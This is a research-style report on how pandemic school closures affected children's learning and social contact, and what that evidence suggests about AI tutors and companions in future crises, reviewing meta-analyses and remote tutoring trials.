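# What pandemic-era child development data predicts about AI companions during crises

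## What lockdowns removed from children's lives and what AI might replace

From March 2020, governments across the world closed schools and limited meetings between households to slow the spread of COVID-19. Children lost contact with teachers, classmates, grandparents and most other people outside the home, for weeks in some countries and for most of two years in others. Researchers tracked what followed through test scores, time diaries and surveys of daily contacts. Families then had almost no access to AI programs that can talk with a child about fractions or a bad day, and that might now fill some of the gaps. Forecasting what such programs could do in the next long closure therefore requires combining evidence about the pandemic with evidence about AI, which were collected for separate purposes.

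### How long schools closed

At the peak of the crisis, more than 1.6 billion learners in over 190 countries were out of school, according to UNESCO data in ReliefWeb's *One year into COVID-19 education disruption*. Duration is harder to state because "closed" could mean a full closure, which stopped ordinary in-person teaching across a country, or a partial closure, which affected only some regions or year groups. Counts of affected pupils at first left out those affected by partial closures, as World Education Blog's *Have we underestimated the number of students affected by school closures?* (2021) pointed out.

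Schools were fully or partially closed for an average of 41 weeks worldwide between March 2020 and February 2022, and for more than 60 weeks in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to the UN Statistics Division. UNICEF's *Education in a Post-COVID World*, which covers the period to July 2022, reports a similar total, with 20 weeks of full closure and 22 of partial closure.

Countries varied widely around these averages. By early June 2021, British schools had been fully or partly closed for 27 weeks, against a world average of 39, according to the Economics Observatory. Uganda's closure lasted two years. UNICEF's *With 23 countries yet to fully reopen schools* (2022) estimated that 147 million children missed more than half of their in-person schooling over two years, or 2 trillion hours in all. The worst cases were concentrated in six countries, where 77 million pupils, most of them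 in Bangladesh and the Philippines, missed almost all in-person teaching up to September 2021, according to UNICEF's *Education disrupted*.

### What children lost

Lessons were the first thing children lost in lockdown. Andrew, Cattan and colleagues (2020), in *Inequalities in Children's Experiences of Home Learning during the COVID‐19 Lockdown*, surveyed parents in England between April and June 2020 and compared their answers with time diaries from 2014–15. Among children aged 8 to 15, learning time fell from 6.3 hours a school day to 4.1. The make-up of those hours changed even more. Before the pandemic, about 90 per cent of learning happened in school, with a teacher nearby. In lockdown, primary pupils had 1.3 hours of online classes a day and secondary pupils had 2, and 36 per cent of the primary pupils had none.

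Pupils themselves reported even less live teaching. *Impact of the COVID-19 lockdown in the United Kingdom* (Pokhilenko, Frew and colleagues, 2025) reports that 687 surveyed UK pupils aged 11 to 15 averaged 0.63 hours a day of live lessons and 3.7 hours of other work from the school. The surveys used different samples, but parents may have counted recorded lessons as online classes, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how much time children had to ask a teacher questions.

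School also gives children contact with adults other than their parents who notice when something is wrong. Jamie Wyss, a school counsellor in Virginia who sent paper packets home to parents when the buildings shut, said in Scientific American's *How COVID Shaped a Resilient Generation of Kids* that "it felt like I abandoned my students." The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Every Story Matters* (2025), which draws on some 54,000 submitted accounts and 439 interviews, describes children who lost their daily respite from caring for a sick parent, and others who could no longer get away from an abuser. Because people chose to submit their accounts, the accounts show what kinds of harm occurred but give little indication of how common each was.

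Gimma, Munday and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in social contacts in England during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used CoMix, a weekly online survey in which parents listed everyone their child had met the day before and touched or exchanged a few words with. School-age children averaged about 15 such contacts a day in September 2020, when schools were open, the same as before the pandemic. At the lowest point they averaged three. Schools stayed open during England's second lockdown, in November 2020, so it helps show how much closing them affected children's contacts. Children had 2.8 times as many contacts as in the first lockdown, while working-age adults had only 6 per cent more. When schools closed again in the third lockdown, children's contacts fell below their level in the first.

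School therefore provided most of a child's daily contacts. The pattern was similar on the continent, where *Social contact patterns during the COVID-19 pandemic in 21 European countries* found that children who did not attend school averaged fewer than five contacts a day in most countries. School holidays can bring a fall of similar size. *Evolution of social contacts patterns in France over the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* reports that French children had about 27 contacts a day in term time and 8 in the summer holidays of 2021. Lockdown kept contacts low for far longer than a summer break and stopped much of what children normally do during the holidays.

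Lockdowns reduced children's play. In Singapore, 64 per cent of parents reported that their child played or exercised outdoors less after lockdown (*COVID-19–Related Life Experiences, Outdoor Play, and Long-term Adiposity Changes*). Andrew and colleagues found that primary pupils in England spent much less time socialising, with playgrounds shut and play dates forbidden. Secondary pupils' socialising time did not drop, most likely because they had moved their friendships online.

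Visits from relatives became rarer too. *National trends in loneliness and social isolation in older adults* reports that even in Sweden, which imposed comparatively few restrictions, 54 per cent of surveyed older people with grandchildren said they met them less often than before. Some children of separated parents went months without seeing one of them. For children in care, video calls replaced visits from their birth families, and a worker in a Scottish children's home told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that this was "not a cuddle from your mum".

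Children under five in England went from about nine contacts a day before the pandemic to fewer than three at the lowest point, so many of them had hardly anyone outside their household to talk to in person.

### What stayed or grew

Parents were around their children more, but were often busy with something else. American time-use data separate childcare as a main activity, such as reading to a child, from hours when a parent has a child in their care while doing something else. Between 2019 and 2020, this second kind of care rose from 5.8 to 7.3 hours a day for employed mothers and from 4.3 to 5.2 for employed fathers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed parents of children under 13 spent more time providing secondary childcare* (2022). Time spent on childcare as a main activity hardly changed, except for schoolwork. On days when adults helped children with their education,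 they spent 2.2 hours on it in 2020, up from 1.0 in 2019 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2021).

Parents surveyed in *Explaining Variation in Parents' and Their Children's Stress During COVID-19 Lockdowns* were more positive, reporting a large rise in direct interaction with their children. The American figures deserve more weight here because they are based on accounts of single days rather than a general sense of change. The 600 children and young people interviewed for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Life changed so quickly* (2025) described both families that grew closer and families that fought more.

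Remote contact also grew. The British pupils surveyed by Pokhilenko and colleagues increased their time chatting with friends on social media from 1.4 to 1.9 hours a day. In France, Italy and Spain, people over 50 who saw less of their children, grandchildren or parents were about 43 percentage points more likely than others to have increased their calls and messages (*Physically distant but socially close*). Remote contact worked better for teenagers than for small children, who often could not use a device or hold a conversation through one, and it did not help children without a phone.

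In a future closure, most children using an AI system would therefore already have a distracted parent at home, perhaps a sibling, and some friends they could see on a screen. A few would have none of these.

### AI tutors and AI companions

From here on, "AI tutor" means software built on a language model that teaches a school subject through dialogue. A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to reply fittingly to what a user writes or says. One AI tutor, Khanmigo, comes from the education nonprofit Khan Academy and runs on OpenAI's technology (LA School Report).

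An AI companion is a chatbot or talking toy that a child uses for company, friendship or emotional support, whether or not its maker designed it for that. The definition is based on use because the same product often serves as both a companion and a tool for other tasks. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* that American children turn to chatbots for homework and also when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. Nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13 (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026).

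The substitutes for school in 2020 were simpler than AI tutors. Countries with long closures relied on online classes, printed modules, and television and radio lessons, according to a UNESCO statement in India Education Diary's *UNESCO warns 117 million students around the world are still out*. Television lessons were the same for every child, and viewers could not ask questions. Typical practice software of the time set problems, marked answers and offered prewritten hints. If a child added 1/3 and 2/4 and got 3/7, that software could mark the answer wrong. An AI tutor can ask how she got it and, if she says she added the tops and then the bottoms, respond to that particular mistake.

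AI tutors may not teach children more than older educational software does. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested the AI tutor Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools, with the tutor set to coach pupils rather than give them answers. Pupils seldom used it, and they gained about as much as others had gained from Khan Academy's practice exercises without AI. AI may have a small advantage over ordinary software when it is part of a structured routine that makes pupils work through their errors, but the delayed-test gains that Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* were only marginally significant.

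AI companions change play from one-sided to two-sided. Children have always talked to dolls and television characters, but Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, point out that an AI toy answers, remembers earlier conversations and offers comfort. This resembles what developmental scientists call "serve and return", the back-and-forth between child and caregiver that helps shape the growing brain. But a toy has no needs of its own, so a child never has to really share with it or make up with it after hurting its feelings. Those frictions may be part of how children learn to get on with people. Shah and Murphy-Reuter also describe a toy that ran low on battery and told a five-year-old to find a charger. He began to search the house, and nothing in the exchange prompted him to fetch an adult.

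### Substitution, displacement and the comparison condition

A hypothetical nine-year-old is due to learn fractions during a term when her school may or may not be open. Whether her result with an AI tutor is good or bad depends on what she would have had without the AI, which is her comparison condition. The test scores below are invented and out of 100.

| Without the AI she would have had | Score in that case | Score with the AI tutor instead | Difference |
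|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Video calls with a teacher | 54 | 52 | −2 |
| A classroom | 60 | 52 | −8 |

The tutor performs identically in every row. It helps a child who has nobody and harms one who gives up a teacher for it.

Substitution is the share of a benefit normally supplied by human contact that something else supplies when the contact is missing:

substitution = (score with the substitute − score with nothing) ÷ (score with the classroom − score with nothing)

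The AI tutor's share is 2 ÷ 10, or 20 per cent, and the video calls' share is 4 ÷ 10, or 40 per cent. Each share covers only one benefit, so a tutor that supplies 20 per cent of the teaching may supply none of what the child got from playtime.

Displacement is the loss of available human contact because a child spends the time with a machine instead. If a child's school offers two half-hour teaching calls a week and she skips one because the AI tutor is less trouble, she loses half an hour of contact a week. If the school offers no calls, the tutor substitutes for the missing teaching, but it could still displace time with her brother in the evening.

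Studies rarely use the same test, so researchers convert scores into standard deviations (SD), which measure the typical spread of scores among pupils. If scores on the fractions test have an SD of 20 points, the tutor's advantage over nothing is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1 SD. If scores follow the usual bell curve, that would move a pupil from the exact middle of the ranking to above about 54 per cent of the others. American pupils' maths scores in autumn 2021 were 0.20 to 0.27 SD below those of 2019, and the offer of Khanmigo raised Tennessee pupils' scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. That gain is about a third of the drop, but the Tennessee pupils used the tutor in daily remedial sessions at school, and their comparison condition was very different from being home alone, so the ratio doesn't show how much of the drop AI could have made up.

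### The chain of inference

No known study has given children a modern AI tutor or companion during a lockdown and measured what it replaced. Estimates therefore have to combine findings from different studies. They also have to treat teaching, early conversation and friendship separately, since AI may do well at one and badly at another.

Estimating how much AI could help children during a school closure requires three kinds of evidence. The first is how much closures lowered test scores, set back language or increased loneliness, compared with what would have happened had schools stayed open. Pandemic data provide direct evidence of this. The second is how much of the loss phone calls, video lessons and practice software recovered. A school that closes in the late 2020s will probably offer some of these again, so the gain from AI is only what it adds to them. The third is the effect of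 AI on children who have access now, which comes from trials of AI tutors and studies of AI companions. Most of these children also have teachers and friends.

The last step is transport, which means applying a result found in one setting to another that differs in known ways. A future closure could resemble the British one of 2020, with children at home, working internet and a parent in the next room. It could also resemble Ukraine in April 2022, where nearly 3 million children attended online classes that air-raid sirens often cut short. The Tennessee result would need a modest adjustment for a closure like Britain's and a very large one for a closure like Ukraine's.

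## How much learning children lost when schools closed

Learning loss is the gap between what pupils achieved and what similar pupils would have achieved without the disruption. Most children kept learning in lockdown, but more slowly than the year group before them, which is why *The impact of COVID-19 on student learning in New South Wales* avoids the term "learning loss". Researchers can measure what pupils achieved from test scores, but they have to estimate how those pupils would have done had schools stayed open, usually from the results of earlier years.

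### Eight weeks at home in the Netherlands

Dutch primary schools test pupils twice a year, in January or February and in June. In 2020 the schools closed on 16 March and reopened on 11 May, so one round of tests came just before the closure and the next just after it. *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Engzell, Frey and Verhagen, 2021) used this timing to measure how eight weeks at home affected pupils' learning. It analysed maths, spelling and reading scores for about 350,000 pupils aged 8 to 11, from 15 per cent of the country's primary schools.

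The researchers converted every score to a percentile and calculated how far pupils moved between the winter and summer tests of 2020. They did the same for 2017, 2018 and 2019, then calculated the difference between 2020 and those years. Pupils had been making slightly more progress each year before the pandemic, so the researchers assumed that this trend would have continued. They also adjusted for differences in the number of days between the tests.

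Dutch pupils in 2020 were 3.16 percentile points, or 0.08 SD, behind. They normally gain 0.3 to 0.4 points a week, so they lost 8 to 10.5 weeks of learning during an 8-week closure. On these figures, the average child learned next to nothing at home. But some studies estimate that the youngest of these children normally progress about twice as fast, which would mean home learning was about half as effective as school.

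Engzell and colleagues tested the result in several ways. When they treated an earlier year as the year of the closure, they found no clear loss. They also checked whether children were merely out of practice at taking tests by looking at a separate timed test of reading words aloud, which covers nothing from the curriculum. Scores on that test fell by 1.19 points, so most of the 3.16-point loss probably reflects material the children had not learned.

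Children whose parents had little schooling lost about 4.3 points, compared with 3.1 for other children. This measure of parents' education is crude because the second group includes 92 per cent of pupils, so a surgeon's children are in the same group as a plumber's.

The Netherlands was close to a best case, with a short closure, evenly funded schools and broadband access as widespread as in any other country. Most Dutch children had the equipment that an AI tutor would need and a school sending them work, yet they fell behind by about as many weeks as they spent at home. Losses varied widely between schools, from nothing to 10 points or more. The closure also lasted only eight weeks, which gave teachers little time to get better at remote lessons.

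### Pooled estimates and why they differ

Meta-analyses average the results of many such studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning*, by Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell, put the average loss at 0.14 SD (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.17). Di Pietro's *The impact of Covid-19 physical school closure on student performance* (2023), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed studies from OECD countries, most of which are rich. *A meta-analysis of students’ academic learning losses* (2025) covers the most studies. *Learning Loss and Recovery from the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), written by Dela Cruz, Adona and colleagues for the Asian Development Bank, included more developing countries than rich ones and reported the loss per year of closure.

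| Review | Studies | Countries | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betthäuser and colleagues | 42 | 15, mostly rich | 0.14 SD |
| Di Pietro | 55 | 21, all in the OECD | 0.11 or 0.17 SD, depending on the method |
| *A meta-analysis of students’ academic learning losses* | 103 | 45 | 0.20 SD |
| Dela Cruz and colleagues | 56 | 36, of which 21 developing | 1.1 years of learning per year of closure |

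Pupils typically improve by about 0.4 SD in a school year, so Betthäuser and colleagues convert their 0.14 SD loss to 35 per cent of a year's learning. The World Bank counts a year as 0.33 SD, which would make the same loss 42 per cent. Reports can therefore give different numbers of months lost for the same drop in test scores.

Some of the spread in the table comes from how the estimates are averaged. Di Pietro's two figures use the same 400 estimates. Treating each estimate as separate evidence gives a loss of 0.11 SD. Allowing for the similarity between estimates from the same study gives 0.17 SD, because it shifts weight towards studies that supplied only one or two. Two Spanish studies with a single estimate each reported losses of 2.34 and 0.95 SD, and the larger would be nearly six years of normal progress. In an average that counts each study once, dropping those two reduces the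 loss from 0.17 to 0.12 SD, so Di Pietro's 0.11 looks like the better guide.

The choice of countries matters more. The studies Betthäuser and colleagues collected range from a loss of 0.65 SD in South Africa to a gain of 0.07 SD in Sweden. About 70 per cent of their estimates come from the United States and Britain, and none from a low-income country. The median loss was 0.37 SD in the four middle-income countries they included (Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and South Africa) and 0.12 SD in rich countries. Longer closures probably explain part of the difference. Di Pietro found a loss of 0.07 SD in OECD countries inside the EU, where full and partial closures averaged 245 days, and 0.14 SD in OECD countries outside the EU, where closures averaged 344 days. A wider spread of countries may also explain the 103-study review's estimate of 0.20 SD, although that review found no significant difference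 between more and less developed countries.

The studies also vary in quality. Betthäuser and colleagues excluded 19 for critical risk of bias before averaging the rest. Common faults were ignoring the pre-pandemic trend and losing track of poorer pupils, who were less likely to sit the later test. In an early review, *Effects of COVID-19-Related School Closures on Student Achievement*, results ranged from a loss of 0.37 SD to a gain of 0.25 SD, and two of the three studies that found gains had followed pupils practising maths in learning software.

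Dela Cruz and colleagues estimate that children lose 1.1 years of learning for each year their school stays shut. The Dutch pupils lost learning at about the same rate. The figure of 35 per cent of a year is an average over closures of every length, so it can't be compared directly with this rate. The rate is more useful for forecasting because nobody knows how long the next closure will last.

Scores from TIMSS, an international test of maths and science for fourth- and eighth-graders, give a lower rate. *The Learning Crisis* (Gajderowicz, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2025) compared 2023 scores with those predicted by each school system's earlier trend, and found pupils 0.11 SD behind on average. An extra 36 weeks of closure, about a school year, was associated with a further drop of 0.07 to 0.21 SD, or between a sixth and a half of a year's learning. This rate is probably lower because pupils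 sat the test a year or more after most schools had reopened, and because the count of weeks includes partial closures, when many children were still in class.

Closures do not explain all of the drop in TIMSS scores either. In eighth-grade maths, girls scored about 16 points below trend and boys about 5, and that difference was no wider in countries with long closures.

Pupils in a rich country that shuts its schools for a few months would probably lose 0.1 to 0.2 SD of learning. The evidence for middle-income countries is much thinner, but it suggests losses at least twice as large. Natural disasters have also led to losses of similar size. Di Pietro cites falls of 0.07 to 0.2 SD among pupils displaced by Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, and of 0.03 to 0.11 SD after floods in Thailand.

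### Why maths suffered more than reading

In the studies that Betthäuser and colleagues collected, the median loss was 0.18 SD in maths and 0.09 SD in reading. The 103-study review also found the largest losses in maths, and no other characteristic it tested, such as school level or study quality, made a significant difference. But Di Pietro found losses of 0.13 SD in maths and science and 0.09 SD in the humanities, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and Engzell and colleagues found little difference between subjects in the Netherlands.

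Summer holidays, absences and extreme weather also tend to set children back more in maths than in reading. The usual explanation, which Betthäuser and colleagues share, is that parents find it easier to help with reading, and that some children practise by reading for pleasure, while few do maths for pleasure.

If that is right, hardly anyone at home could take over the maths teacher's work of introducing unfamiliar methods and finding out where a child was going wrong. An AI tutor can attempt both. In reading, parents or books had already made up some of the loss, so an AI tutor has less to add.

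### Why poorer and weaker pupils lost more

Betthäuser and colleagues found that the gap between richer and poorer pupils widened in a large majority of 211 estimates, in both maths and reading and at both primary and secondary level. They counted the estimates because the studies measured family background in too many ways (parents' income, parents' education, free school meals) to average the results.

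The gap between poorer and richer children has several likely causes. Poorer children had worse access to devices, homes less suited to study and less help from parents and teachers, and they may have found it harder to work alone. Donated laptops with an AI tutor would fix the lack of devices and supply some of the missing help, but they would not give a child a quiet room or get the child to start working. In the Netherlands, the gap opened despite excellent internet access, which suggests that devices were not the main problem.

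In 2022, the questionnaire that accompanies PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, covered remote learning. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that almost half of pupils said they had struggled to motivate themselves to do schoolwork, and that a third often did not fully understand their assignments. An AI tutor is built to help pupils who do not understand an assignment, but it is much less clear what it does for those who never start the work.

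The TIMSS results show a similar pattern. Gajderowicz and colleagues found that pupils near the bottom of the range (the 10th percentile) had fallen 0.14 to 0.21 SD below trend, while those near the top showed no significant loss. Weak pupils are not always from poor families, but the two groups overlap, and both rely heavily on school. Children who could teach themselves from a worksheet probably lost little, while those who lost most needed an adult to explain the work and keep them at it. Software that waits for a question can explain but does not keep a child working. In New South Wales, where children spent 8 to 10 weeks at home, the largest losses were in maths among Year 3 pupils, aged about eight, in disadvantaged schools.

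Betthäuser and colleagues found the same median loss, 0.12 SD, in primary and secondary schools. Older pupils may cope better alone, but some countries, including Denmark, kept them at home for longer, partly on that assumption, so the two effects may have cancelled out. Comparing losses per week of closure avoids this problem. In TIMSS, each week was associated with about twice as large a drop in maths among eighth-graders as among fourth-graders. One possible reason is that fewer parents understand eighth-grade algebra than fourth-grade maths.

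### Recovery since schools reopened

Dela Cruz and colleagues found that children lost 1.1 years of learning from a year of closure, and that reopening cut this loss to 0.5 years. But Betthäuser and colleagues found no narrowing of the loss up to spring 2022, and Di Pietro found larger losses in tests taken in 2021 or later (0.14 SD) than in those from 2020 (0.08 SD). Some of the disagreement may arise because children tested in 2021 could have been through a second or third closure. The reviews also compare different children, in different countries, at each date.

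The newest international results show no general recovery. Between 2018 and 2022, average PISA scores fell by about 15 points in maths and 10 in reading in participating countries, according to Fortune's *School children around the world saw an ‘unprecedented drop in performance’* (2023). Twenty points is roughly what a 15-year-old learns in a year. Between 2022 and 2025, when most schools were open, the OECD average fell by another 9 points in maths and 14 in reading, to the lowest levels PISA has recorded. One in five 15-year-olds in OECD countries is now a low performer in all three subjects of maths, reading and science, up from 16 per cent in 2022, according to the OECD (2026).

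School closures can explain only part of this. The pupils who sat PISA in 2025 were 10 or 11 when the pandemic began. Since 2022, reading scores have fallen by 21 points in Sweden, where schools did not close in spring 2020, and have not changed significantly in Costa Rica, where they closed for about 20 weeks. The pattern by family background has also reversed, with reading scores falling by 20 points among advantaged pupils after 2022 and by 4 among disadvantaged pupils. The OECD suggests several causes, including shorter attention, disrupted lessons, more absence and less reading of long texts, and adds that the pandemic may have started or sped up some of these changes.

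American data follow the recovery more closely. The Education Scorecard (called the Education Recovery Scorecard until 2026), a project of researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Dartmouth, puts state test results for roughly 35 million pupils in grades 3 to 8 on a single scale. Stanford (2025) reported that in spring 2024 the average pupil was still nearly half a grade behind the average pupil of 2019 in maths and reading. By then, maths scores had been rising since 2022, as fast as they had before 2013. Reading scores kept falling until 2024 and showed the first signs of improvement in 2025, according to the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *New Education Scorecard Finds “U-Shaped Recovery”* (2026).

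The Scorecard also shows that American scores had been falling since 2013, and that reading scores fell as fast from 2017 to 2019 as they did during the pandemic. If reading scores would have kept falling at that rate anyway, closures added little to the decline, and an AI tutor in every American home in 2020 could have prevented little closure-related reading loss. A simple comparison with 2019 overstates the damage in countries where scores were already falling, and understates it in countries where they were rising, such as the Netherlands.

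A rise in average scores can also mislead, because each round of tests covers a new group of children. In US federal test results released in June 2026, nine-year-olds scored four points higher than in 2022 in both maths and reading, while 13-year-olds had made no measurable progress since 2023, according to IBTimes UK's *Federal Test Data Shows US Students Are Still Behind Pre-Pandemic Levels* (2026). Most of those nine-year-olds started school after the closures, so they missed less. The 13-year-olds, who were in the early years of primary school in 2020, have not caught up.

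Absence has slowed the recovery a little. In 2024–25, 23 per cent of American pupils were chronically absent, against 15 per cent before the pandemic, but the Scorecard researchers estimate that normal attendance would have added only 0.03 to 0.05 of a grade. Money seems to have mattered more. The richest and poorest districts have improved most since 2022, and those in the middle, which received little federal relief money, have improved least. The researchers estimate that without federal relief, the average high-poverty district would still be at its 2022 level of achievement.

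## How well phone calls, video tutoring and software replaced school

While schools were shut, several teams of researchers tested whether individual remote help could make up for missed lessons. They randomly chose which families to offer tutoring by phone or video, and later compared the children's test scores with those of families who got no offer. These trials are the closest precedents for AI tutoring in a crisis, because the children were at home and were compared with children whose schools were also closed. Most of the results below are assignment effects, meaning the average effect of the offer, counting families who never picked up the phone. The trials measured what tutoring added during a closure, but they can't show what share of school it replaced because none included children whose schools stayed open.

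### Tutoring that raised test scores

Days before Botswana closed its schools in March 2020, staff of an education charity collected 7,550 phone numbers from primary schools. In *School's Out*, Angrist, Bergman and Matsheng describe enrolling 4,550 of these households, each with a child in grades 3 to 5, and splitting them at random into three equal groups. One group got a weekly text message with a few maths problems. Another got the same text and a weekly call of 15 to 20 minutes, in which an instructor asked the parent to put the phone on speaker and worked through the problems with the child. The third group got no texts or calls.

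After four months, children who got calls and texts were 0.12 standard deviations ahead of those who got nothing. Texts alone made no difference. The researchers tested children by phone, allowed two minutes per question and counted an answer only if the child could explain it, which made it harder for parents to help.

This phone programme did better when other organisations copied it, though education programmes often do worse. *Mobile education builds resilience during shocks in five countries* (Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 16,936 households in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda. Eight weeks of texts and 20-minute calls raised maths scores by 0.32 SD on average, and texts alone raised them by 0.08 SD. The gains were largest in Uganda, where 48 per cent of the fourth-graders who got calls could do division by the end of the trial. Among fourth-graders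 there who got no help, the share fell from 17 to 10 per cent over the same period.

A typhoon destroyed 4,000 classrooms in the Philippines during the trial there. Phone calls still raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations in the affected areas, but texts alone did not prevent losses, according to *Building Resilient Education Systems* (Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues, 2023).

Italy's programme was more intensive. Volunteer university students tutored disadvantaged middle-school pupils by video for three hours a week. The 2020 trial covered 1,059 pupils, according to J-PAL's *Improving Educational Outcomes through Online Tutoring during Schools Closures in Italy*. *Apart but Connected* (Carlana and La Ferrara, 2025) found that individual tutoring raised maths scores by 0.22 SD. Gains were larger with more hours of tutoring and smaller when pupils were taught in groups.

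The Italian researchers ran a second trial in 2022, after the closures, and found almost the same gain in maths, 0.20 SD. Most trials of AI tutors took place while schools were open, and if tutoring adds about as much either way, their results need less adjustment to predict effects during a closure. But this evidence comes from one programme in one country, and the pattern did not hold for wellbeing. Tutoring improved pupils' psychological wellbeing, aspirations and social and emotional skills in 2020 but not in 2022, probably because the tutor provided company that pupils could find elsewhere in a normal year. In an earlier version of the paper, Carlana and La Ferrara reported larger gains in wellbeing for immigrant children, who may have had fewer other people to talk to.

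Hassan, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *Telementoring and Homeschooling during School Closures*, tested phone calls aimed as much at mothers as at children in rural Bangladesh, where schools stayed shut for 18 months. The trial included 838 mothers, each with a child in grades 1 to 3. University students volunteered to phone half of them for 30 minutes a week over 13 weeks. The volunteers spent about 12 minutes of each call on textbook problems the child had got stuck on, and much of the rest talking with the mother about setting aside time for study, helping with homework and encouraging her child. Families also got printed solutions to the textbook problems so that everyone could follow the same steps.

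A month after the calls ended, the mentored children scored 0.66 SD higher than the comparison group in English and 0.56 SD higher in maths. A year later, the gaps were 0.30 and 0.44 SD. The comparison group's scores had fallen during the closure while the mentored children's stayed roughly level, so the programme mostly prevented losses.

These effects are very large compared with the median programme in poorer countries, which raises scores by about 0.10 SD, according to a review that Angrist and colleagues cite. This is partly because the tests covered a narrow range of skills. The Bangladeshi test had six English questions and five maths questions, modelled on the textbooks the volunteers and children had used, and mentored children got about one more question right in each subject. The main measure in the five-country trials was whether a child could add, subtract, multiply and divide.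 A broad school exam would probably have shown smaller gains, so the 0.32 SD gain from phone calls is not directly comparable to the average learning loss of 0.14 SD.

### Tutoring that did not

Sierra Leone closed its schools at the end of March 2020 and broadcast lessons by radio. *Live tutoring calls did not improve learning during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Crawfurd, Evans and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of phone calls meant to support those broadcasts, with 4,399 primary pupils from 25 government schools. Each child in the tutored groups was due two calls a week for 16 weeks, one from a maths teacher and one from a reading teacher. The teachers followed a script that reviewed the latest radio lesson. Every family, including those in the comparison group, was also due text reminders, so the trial measured what calls added to radio and texts.

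The calls had no effect on maths or language scores. The trial was large enough to rule out gains above 0.08 SD in maths and 0.05 SD in language, or 0.12 and 0.15 SD after allowing for pupils who missed the final test. Teachers made only about half of the planned calls, but this does not seem to be why the programme failed, because private-school teachers made more calls than government teachers and their pupils scored no better.

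A bigger problem was that a third of the children who were supposed to get calls never listened to the radio lessons. Some families shared one phone, so the call had to wait until a parent came home. A pupil who took his calls at night told interviewers, "I will just pretend that I understood the lesson". Others said their teacher did not speak Mende, the local language, or that they struggled without a blackboard.

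*A Cautionary Tale of Tutoring Hard-to-Reach Students in Kenya* (Schueler and Rodriguez-Segura) tested two kinds of weekly call from teachers over seven weeks, with 8,319 pupils from 105 schools. Five-minute calls to check on the child's work had no effect on maths. Among pupils who came back after their schools reopened, those in the group given 15-minute tutoring calls did worse in maths than those who got no calls. This was partly because the weaker pupils, who were the most likely to benefit, were the least likely to return and take the test. The calls also took time away from more productive study.

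| Trial | Children or households | Planned live contact | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 4,550 | about 3 hours | +0.12 SD |
| Five countries | 16,936 | about 2 hours 40 minutes | +0.32 SD |
| Italy, 2020 | 1,059 | 3 hours a week | +0.22 SD in maths |
| Rural Bangladesh | 838 | 6 hours 30 minutes | +0.56 to 0.66 SD after a month |
| Sierra Leone | 4,399 | 8 hours over two subjects | none |
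| Kenya (15-minute calls) | 8,319, including the other groups | 1 hour 45 minutes | negative among pupils who returned |

Dela Cruz and colleagues also pooled studies of measures against learning loss and found that tutoring, in person or by phone, helped on average. But the average is less useful for predicting how well an AI tutor would work than the differences between the programs that succeeded and those that failed, since an AI tutor might share features of either.

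### Why the results differ

Hours of contact explain little of the difference in results between programmes. Children in Sierra Leone received 13 to 19 calls on average, and parents said a typical call lasted 22 minutes, for a total of five to seven hours. The maths calls alone took roughly three hours, about the same as in Botswana or the five-country trials. More tutoring helped within the Italian programme, but only because the tutoring there was effective.

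The caller's job does not explain much of the difference either. Crawfurd and colleagues note that the trials in Sierra Leone and Kenya used schoolteachers, while the early successes used charity staff or university students, who may have had more skill or better training. In the later five-country trials, Angrist and colleagues tested this in Nepal and the Philippines by randomly assigning either government teachers or charity instructors to make the calls. The teachers did at least as well.

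Angrist and colleagues think the results depended on targeting, which means pitching each lesson at what the child can already do. Their instructors tested children often and moved them from addition to subtraction when they were ready. In Bangladesh, the volunteers started from problems the child had failed to solve that week. In Sierra Leone, a child who couldn't yet add got the same script as a classmate who could. The monitoring data also fit this explanation. Instructors pitched the lesson correctly for 51 per cent of pupils in Nepal and 82 per cent in Uganda, where the gains were much larger.

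But Uganda was also the last trial to start, and its schools stayed shut for almost two years. Fewer than 22 per cent of households there had received any recent calls from other educators. With only five countries, it is hard to tell whether better targeting or greater need produced the larger gains.

The only randomised test of targeting, in Botswana, gave weak results. From the fifth week, some children got problems matched to their level. They gained 0.08 SD on the main maths measure, compared with 0.07 SD for children with unmatched problems. Matched problems seemed to help more with fractions and place value, but those differences could be due to chance. The targeting was mild, based on one test halfway through, so this is only weak evidence against the idea. An AI tutor could adjust after every answer, which would be an important advantage if targeting is what made the calls work.

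Another possible explanation is how much the child studied after the call. Bangladeshi mothers who got calls reported spending 22 more minutes a day teaching their children. If they kept that up throughout the 13 weeks, it would come to about 33 hours, five times the total length of the calls. This extra teaching is a likely reason the children improved nearly as much in Bangla and general knowledge, which the volunteers did not teach, as in English and maths. A year later, the mothers were still spending 14 minutes a day more than mothers in the comparison group, and the children's fathers had started to help too.

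In Sierra Leone, parents who got calls were somewhat more likely to talk about school with their child, but the children's total study time did not rise. In Kenya, the calls replaced other study. The three trials therefore fit the idea that a call helps most when it leads to extra work at home. An AI tutor that a child uses instead of a workbook would add less than one that gets a parent and child to study together for another 20 minutes.

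Pupils' starting level does not explain why children gained in some trials and not in others. Weaker children gained most from the Bangladeshi calls at first, but that difference disappeared within a year. In the five-country trials, children gained about the same amount whatever they knew at the start, and in Sierra Leone neither weak nor strong pupils gained.

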